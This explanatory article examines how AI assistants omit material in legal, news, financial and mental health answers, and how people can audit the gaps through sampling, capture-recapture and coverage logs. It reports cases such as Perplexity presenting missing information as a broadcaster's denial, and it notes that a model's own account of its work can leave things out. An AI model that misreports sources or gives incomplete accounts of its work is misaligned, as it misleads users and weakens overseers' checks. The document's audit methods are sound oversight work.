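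The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but passed only 42.9% of the questions. If it had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine items, it would meet all nine only 23% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain questions.

About 41% of the failed answers lacked at least one of the most important items, such as the central legal conclusion. Many of the others lacked a specific statute, case or interpretation. Drozdov and colleagues call these missing elements, but the scores don't separate omissions from errors, because an answer with the wrong conclusion also lacks the right one.

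Models did worst when they had to reconcile several authorities or resolve a conflict between them. They passed 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the others. Models that searched more weren't more successful. Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 turns per question and passed 15.5%, while Opus 4.8 took about 12 turns. On DeepSearchQA, the same model found more complete lists with more turns than with fewer, but a weak model can search for a long time without recognizing the case that matters.

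By November 5, 2026, the top score had risen to 55.8%, with Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, one question ahead of Claude Opus 5 and two other models on the 208-question set. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%.

The gap is even wider when the agent must produce finished legal documents from a set of files, without internet access. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks models on tasks of this kind written by Harvey, a legal AI company. Gemini 4 Argon, which led the ranking on November 19, met 96.3% of the individual criteria but met all of them in only 27.1% of the tasks. A 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would lead to about that completion rate if each task had about 35 independent criteria.

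Neither ranking shows how many of these tasks a lawyer would pass. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) covers a different Vals AI report, from October 2025, and says the AI products tested were at least as accurate as lawyers on legal research questions. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, so the result doesn't apply to Westlaw or Lexis.

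### The lawyer still has to answer for it

Lawyers who use an AI assistant still have a duty to supervise the work. Magesh and colleagues mention guidance on AI from the bar associations of California, New York and Florida. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Judges can't tell from such a disclosure whether the assistant overlooked a case.

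The client usually bears the loss first. If the trucking company follows incomplete advice, it is in default, though it may be able to sue its lawyer. Afane and colleagues count more than 400 court cases worldwide in which someone relied on citations or statutes that AI had invented, mostly with general chatbots. None of these legal studies traces a client's loss to an omission, but that is weak evidence that such losses are rare. An opposing lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist and tell the judge, but has no reason to point out a good argument that the other side missed.

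### Missing context in the news

People who ask an assistant about the news normally have no professional checking the answer for them. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how well this works. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some added questions about local news, which brought the total to more than 3,000 responses. Journalists rated each response on several criteria. These are the results for the 2,709 responses to the shared questions:

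| Significant problem with | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| at least one criterion | 45% |
| sources | 31% |
| accuracy | 20% |
| missing context | 14% |
| opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Significant inaccuracies were somewhat more common than significant gaps in context, unlike in most of the studies of doctors' notes. The 31% figure for problems with sources covers both responses with no sources, which are incomplete, and responses that cite a page for something it doesn't contain, which make a false claim. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists these as separate problems. Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant problems with sources in 72% of its responses, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants, and 42% of its responses had no link to a specific page.

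The toolkit also separates missing facts from missing viewpoints. When an Italian broadcaster asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot didn't mention a diver's death that had long delayed the work. Its answer about Chinese exports cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one side's view.

A missing detail can also make a true number misleading. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, which sounds like about one in nine. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

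An assistant can turn a lack of information into a false statement. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

Copilot's responses had significant gaps in context 23% of the time, compared with around 10% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thinks this is because Copilot gives the shortest answers.

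One weakness of the study is that the broadcasters who rated the responses compete with the assistants for audiences and want more control over how the assistants use their work. Their ratings also varied a lot. One broadcaster found significant problems in 26% of responses and another in 67%, though the languages and sources differed too. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suggests that this may explain why Gemini so often claimed to be using a broadcaster's reports without linking to any, so sourcing problems may be less common with ordinary questions than the study found.

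The share of the assistants' responses in which BBC journalists found a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

### News questions in 2026

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes the closest successor. Over two weeks in February, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reports in six languages. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly.

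This doesn't mean that the problems of 2025 had mostly gone away, because each question asked for one detail, such as a number or a name, and a chatbot could get full marks without giving any context. When Suzgun and Zou had the chatbots answer in their own words instead, accuracy was 16% to 17% lower.

The study is more useful for showing how missed documents lead to wrong answers. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it answered from a different source on the same topic. When it found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

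The problem was worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in the other languages. For example, one question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Readers would see only the chatbot's confidently stated figure and wouldn't know that it had missed the Hindi report.

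The companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current products. Errors still misinform readers, and news organizations can lose trust over mistakes they didn't make. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. A journalist who uses an assistant for research remains responsible for the published story, but when a reader asks the assistant directly, no editor sees the answer first.

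### What is in the 57%

Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, found that chatbots fail 57% of financial questions, in a study reported in September 2026. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, on subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The 57% is the average failure rate of 17 models, excluding one that had been retired.

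Many of the answers described as wrong in the headline were incomplete. As in the legal benchmarks, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The most common failures, at 37.1%, were answers that were incomplete in some general way. Another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Together, these make up more than half of the failures, or roughly 32% of all answers. Invented rules caused 6.1% of the failures, about 3% of all answers, and outdated rules caused 2.3% of the failures. Randall doesn't break down the remaining 36.1%, which could include wrong calculations, so the total share of false answers is unknown.

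The strict scoring probably explains why the models passed only 54% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and required no calculation. An answer that most people would find helpful can fail because it lacks one expected warning. Saturn also has a commercial interest in a strict standard, since advisers are its customers. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the 57% figure.

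The best model, Claude Opus 5, gave passing answers to 61% of all questions but only 33% of the hard ones, which involved several interacting tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. People who can't afford an adviser are the most likely to use a free chatbot, so they bear much of the harm from missing limits and deadlines.

The models in Saturn's report were recent when it was published, but some already have successors. These may leave out as much or more. On the legal research ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.5%, almost five points below Opus 5.

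A financial adviser who uses one of these models is still responsible for the advice and should know which limits and deadlines apply, but someone who asks a chatbot how to avoid a tax charge on a pension may not know that there is a deadline.

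## Why omissions escape checking and how to find them

Looking up every rule mentioned in an answer about pensions won't reveal a missing deadline. Similarly, opening the nine contracts on the lawyer's list only confirms that those nine belong there. To find the three contracts the assistant missed, the lawyer has to search the remaining files, which is the task the assistant was given.

A cleverer check of the nine doesn't help either, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. The nine contracts would look the same whether none of the rejected files had the clause or all of them did, so any method that checks only the nine must give the same answer in both cases. To be right in the second case, its upper limit on the number of missed contracts would have to count every rejected file, which makes the limit useless.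 The proof assumes that nothing else is known. If the seller had disclosed that there were twelve such contracts, the lawyer would know that three were missing, though not which three.

### What users notice

The finding that users gave no overt sign of trouble in 78% of failures comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Potts and Sudhof took 196,704 English conversations and had Claude Sonnet tag each one for signs of trouble, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. After they removed immediate refusals, 168,563 conversations remained. The assistant failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 of these, and the user openly showed that something was wrong in only 6,582 of those failures.

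The 78% partly reflects how people use chatbots. In 63.5% of the conversations, the user sent a single message and so had no chance to react within the chat. In longer conversations, 54.7% of failures were invisible. Some silent users may also have noticed the problem and left.

Omissions are not a separate category in this study. The most common invisible failure was drift, where the assistant addresses a related goal instead of the user's own, followed by confident wrong answers. The real number of failures is probably higher than the study's count, because the researchers told the tagging model to skip doubtful cases, and judge models tend to miss omissions.

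Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus review 1,044 of these failures from 2023 and 2024, and it classified 94% as likely to persist with a more capable model. This is weak evidence about current products because it is one model's prediction about a hypothetical.

Anthropic's more recent *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced a document, code or similar output. Users in these conversations were more likely than those in the others to clarify their goals (by 14.7 percentage points), but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points) or check facts (by 3.7 points). One explanation is that polished work looks finished, but Anthropic points out that people may also check such work outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

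Reliable figures on how often workers check AI output are hard to find because much of this checking leaves no record. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Checking can also use up the time the assistant saved.

It is also hard to know when to stop checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who observes that people usually know when they have finished writing something. Someone checking a document doesn't know whether it contains an error, or where. A checker looking for wrong statements can at least stop at the last page, but a search for omissions has no fixed end point.

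### A second model as reviewer

A common remedy is to have another model review the answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested this with 240 lists of words that share a meaning, taken from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. The reviewers were open models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Each reviewer received a list in three versions: complete, with two wrong words added, and with two right words removed. It had to name any words to delete or add.

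| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Unneeded additions per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models added words, but rarely the right ones. The largest model found more of the right words, mostly because it suggested far more words overall. WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a few of the additions counted as unneeded may have been correct.

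The paper also tested GPT-5.1 on an easier task, in which it could see all 15 candidate words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 found the missing words 63.6% of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the complete lists. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first, and the 9.2 points left are too few to rule out chance. This scoring is harsh, because the first figure counts only the words that were really missing, while the second counts any addition. GPT-5.1's suggestions can still be useful if someone can check them quickly, as when a second model lists five more contracts and the lawyer only has to open five files.

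If a reviewer is much better at deleting wrong items than at adding missing ones, omissions can become a larger share of the remaining errors. Such a reviewer would probably remove the four wrong contracts from the list of sixteen and leave the list of nine unchanged. The paper reports a similar pattern in a real product that used models to write answer keys and then used other models to challenge them. Among the errors in the keys, missing answers outnumbered wrong ones ten to one.

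Reasoning may help. The paper's main tests had reasoning turned off. When GPT-5.1 had to write such a rule-based list itself, its F1 rose from 0.67 without reasoning to 0.98 with it, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.88 to 0.96. With reasoning, a model can apply the rule to one word after another. Even without reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B reached an F1 of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but only 0.48 when it listed them. This is another reason for the lawyer to have each file checked separately instead of asking for a list.

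Asking the same model for more lists is less promising. In another of the paper's tests, ten merged lists still contained at most 55% of the right answers.

### Omissions in mental health chats

If someone tells a chatbot that they have been having thoughts of hurting themselves, and it suggests talking to a friend or family member, the advice isn't false, but it leaves out crisis lines, emergency services and professional help. This example comes from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, which tested whether software can catch such omissions.

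The researchers collected 3,368 chatbot responses, and 124 of them (3.7%) had an omission. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, labeled each response, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The researchers tried two ways to detect omissions. In the first, a model judged directly whether something important was missing. In the second, a model rated narrower features that experts look for, such as hedging, emotional tone and professional appropriateness, and a small program trained on the human labels combined the ratings.

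| Omission detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 53.8% | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 24.1% | 71.8% | 0.36 |
| o3 as judge | 20.2% | 85.6% | 0.33 |
| Expert features and trained program | 66.0% | 62.9% | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that the human expertise makes detection more reliable. For omissions, the evidence is weak because the rows don't seem to describe the same test. The published accuracy figures imply that about half of the responses had omissions in the tests of GPT-4o-mini and the trained program, but only about 18% did in the tests of GPT-5 and o3. Precision falls when fewer responses have omissions, even if the detector is equally good. In a separate test with equal numbers of good and incomplete responses, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.68, and 0.70 after it was shown two examples, both higher than the trained program's score. But a detector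 that flagged every response in that test would score 0.67.

At the real omission rate of 3.7%, any of these detectors would raise many false alarms. Out of 1,000 responses, 37 would have an omission. The trained program would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag more than 300 other responses, so only about one warning in fifteen would be right. A fixed rule is probably better for the most dangerous cases. For example, if a message mentions self-harm, the software can check whether the reply contains a crisis line number.

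Judge models also disagree with each other. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had several small open models grade answers to simulated mental health patients. The average number of omissions found depended on which model wrote the answers and which one graded them. Even on simpler questions, such as whether an answer advised seeing a doctor, the judges' average agreement was 0.118 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper recommends using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

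### Sampling the rejected files

Lawyers in large court cases must hand over relevant documents from collections that nobody can read in full, so they have long had to estimate what a search missed. They can do this without a complete list of the relevant documents by reading a random sample of the files the search rejected.

Suppose a tool searches 100,000 files and returns 900, all of them relevant. A lawyer then reads 1,000 random files from the 99,100 that the tool rejected, and finds two relevant ones. That is 0.2% of the sample, and 0.2% of 99,100 is about 198 missed files. The estimated recall is therefore

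900 / (900 + 198) ≈ 0.82

An estimate based on two files is very imprecise, however. If the tool had missed 714 files, a sample of 1,000 would still contain two or fewer of them 2.5% of the time, and if it had missed only 24, the sample would contain two or more 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the number of missed files therefore runs from about 24 to 714. The interval for recall runs from about 0.56 to 0.97, so the tool may have missed anywhere from about 3% to 44% of the relevant files.

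Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. The table assumes that relevant files keep turning up at about the same rate.

| Files read | Relevant files found | 95% interval for recall | Time at one minute per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 17 hours |
| 2,400 | 5 | 0.65 to 0.93 | 40 hours |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.75 to 0.88 | 167 hours |

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal work on samples of 2,399, the size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin applies to the share of rejected files that are relevant, and 2% of the 99,100 rejected files is 1,982, more than twice as many relevant files as the tool found. The margin is narrower when relevant files are this rare, but the table shows that recall remains uncertain. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), Grossman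 and Cormack warn that such samples can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

Finding no relevant files in the sample doesn't prove that none were missed either. If a sample of about 3 × N / m files from N rejected ones contains no relevant files, it rules out m or more missed files with 95% confidence. To show that recall is at least 0.95 in this example, the lawyer would have to rule out 48 or more missed files, which means reading about 6,200 files without finding a relevant one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no valid method can do fundamentally better, even if it chooses each file based on what the earlier ones contained.

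This makes sampling a poor way to find three missing contracts. If the company has 3,000 files and the assistant returned nine, a random sample of 300 of the remaining files has only a 27% chance of including any of the three. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the lawyer would have to read about 1,900 files.

Several mistakes can make a sample look better than it should:

- **Reusing it.** Suppose the two missed files use the phrase "beneficial ownership", and the lawyer adds this to the search. The new search finds both, so the old sample now contains no missed files. That doesn't show that the new search found everything else, and only a fresh sample can test it.
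- **Telling readers what the tool decided.** Someone who knows that the tool rejected a file may be inclined to agree. Grossman and Cormack insist on blind assessment, which a firm can arrange by mixing in some of the files that the tool returned.
- **Sampling only the last step.** If a keyword filter keeps 70% of the relevant files, the tool finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of what is left, the overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. A sample of the tool's rejects alone would suggest 80%.

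Readers also disagree about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack write that an expert who read an entire collection would get roughly 65% recall and 65% precision when scored against a second expert's judgments. A recall of 0.82 therefore also depends on who read the sample.

### What two searches have in common

Comparing two independent searches can also give an estimate of what is missing, with much less reading. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If the first search finds A items, the second finds B, and both find C of the same ones, the estimated total is

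A × B / C

Suppose the assistant finds nine contracts, a second search finds eight, and six are on both lists. The second search found six of the assistant's nine, or two thirds. If its eight contracts are also two thirds of the total, there are twelve. The two lists together contain eleven, so one is probably still missing.

This only works if the two searches miss things independently. Suppose three of the twelve contracts use an unusual phrase that both searches miss. Each search finds eight of the other nine, and seven are on both lists. The estimate is 8 × 8 / 7, or about nine contracts, and the two lists together contain nine, so the lawyer would conclude that nothing is missing. The estimate can instead be too high if the searches tend to find different kinds of files. For example, if one mostly finds scanned files and the other mostly finds typed ones, few contracts will be on both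 lists.

Running the same assistant twice is therefore a poor test. Combining a keyword search with an embedding search, or using a model from another company, would be better, though even those can share a weakness. A list of contracts the lawyer already knows about can also serve as the second search. If the assistant found only three of the four contracts the lawyer remembers, that is a useful warning, although four are too few for a reliable estimate.

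With several searches, the number of items found only once is informative. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen items as roughly

(items found once)² / (2 × items found twice)

If four contracts turned up in only one search each and two turned up in exactly two, about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 more are probably missing. A majority vote would discard the contracts found only once, although they are the best sign that the search isn't finished. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this kind of estimate to decide when human reviewers can stop. In simulations, a cautious version that relied on the 95% interval matched the recall of earlier methods with less reading. But every version of the formula misses contracts that none of the searches could have found.

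### What the assistant never opened

Some gaps are visible without any statistics if the software records what it did. A coverage report for the lawyer's request might look like this:

| | Files |
|---|---|
| In the company's folder | 3,000 |
| Added since the last index update | 19 |
| Unreadable scans | 41 |
| Searchable | 2,940 |
| Returned by at least one search | 260 |
| Opened and read in full | 85 |
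| Listed as containing the clause | 9 |

The lawyer should start with the first 60 files that were left out, because no search could have found the clause in them. At a minute each, they take an hour to check. The next to check are the 175 files that a search returned but the assistant never opened, since it judged them from an excerpt at most. The report should also give the queries, the date of the index and the reason the assistant stopped, such as a cap on the number of searches.

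The software should compile these figures from its own log, because a model's account of its work can also leave things out. Logs can have gaps too. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate the missing actions, so far only with synthetic data. Even a complete log shows only that the model received a file, not whether it overlooked a clause while reading.

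The checks differ greatly in cost. These are rough figures for the lawyer's 3,000 files, assuming one minute of the lawyer's time per file, except for the contracts on the list, which take longer to read:

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the three contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Open the nine listed contracts | an hour | none |
| Ask a second model what is missing | a few cents, plus a minute per suggestion | low, unless it can search the files |
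| Search again with a different method | a few dollars at most, plus a minute per new result | good, unless both methods share a weakness |
| Read 300 random rejected files | five hours | 27% for at least one |
| Read the 60 files that weren't searchable | an hour | certain for any that are among them |
| Have a model read every file | about $50 | good for readable files |

The last figure assumes 8,000 tokens per contract and a price of $2 per million tokens. For a collection of this size, reading every contract can cost less than an hour of the lawyer's time, so there is little reason to rely on a search that keeps only 20 passages. Reading everything is no longer practical with millions of files, so it becomes more useful to run periodic audits with a method like Re:CAP and check samples of the rejected files. On the open web, the lawyer can only compare different searches and ask which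 sources the assistant didn't check.
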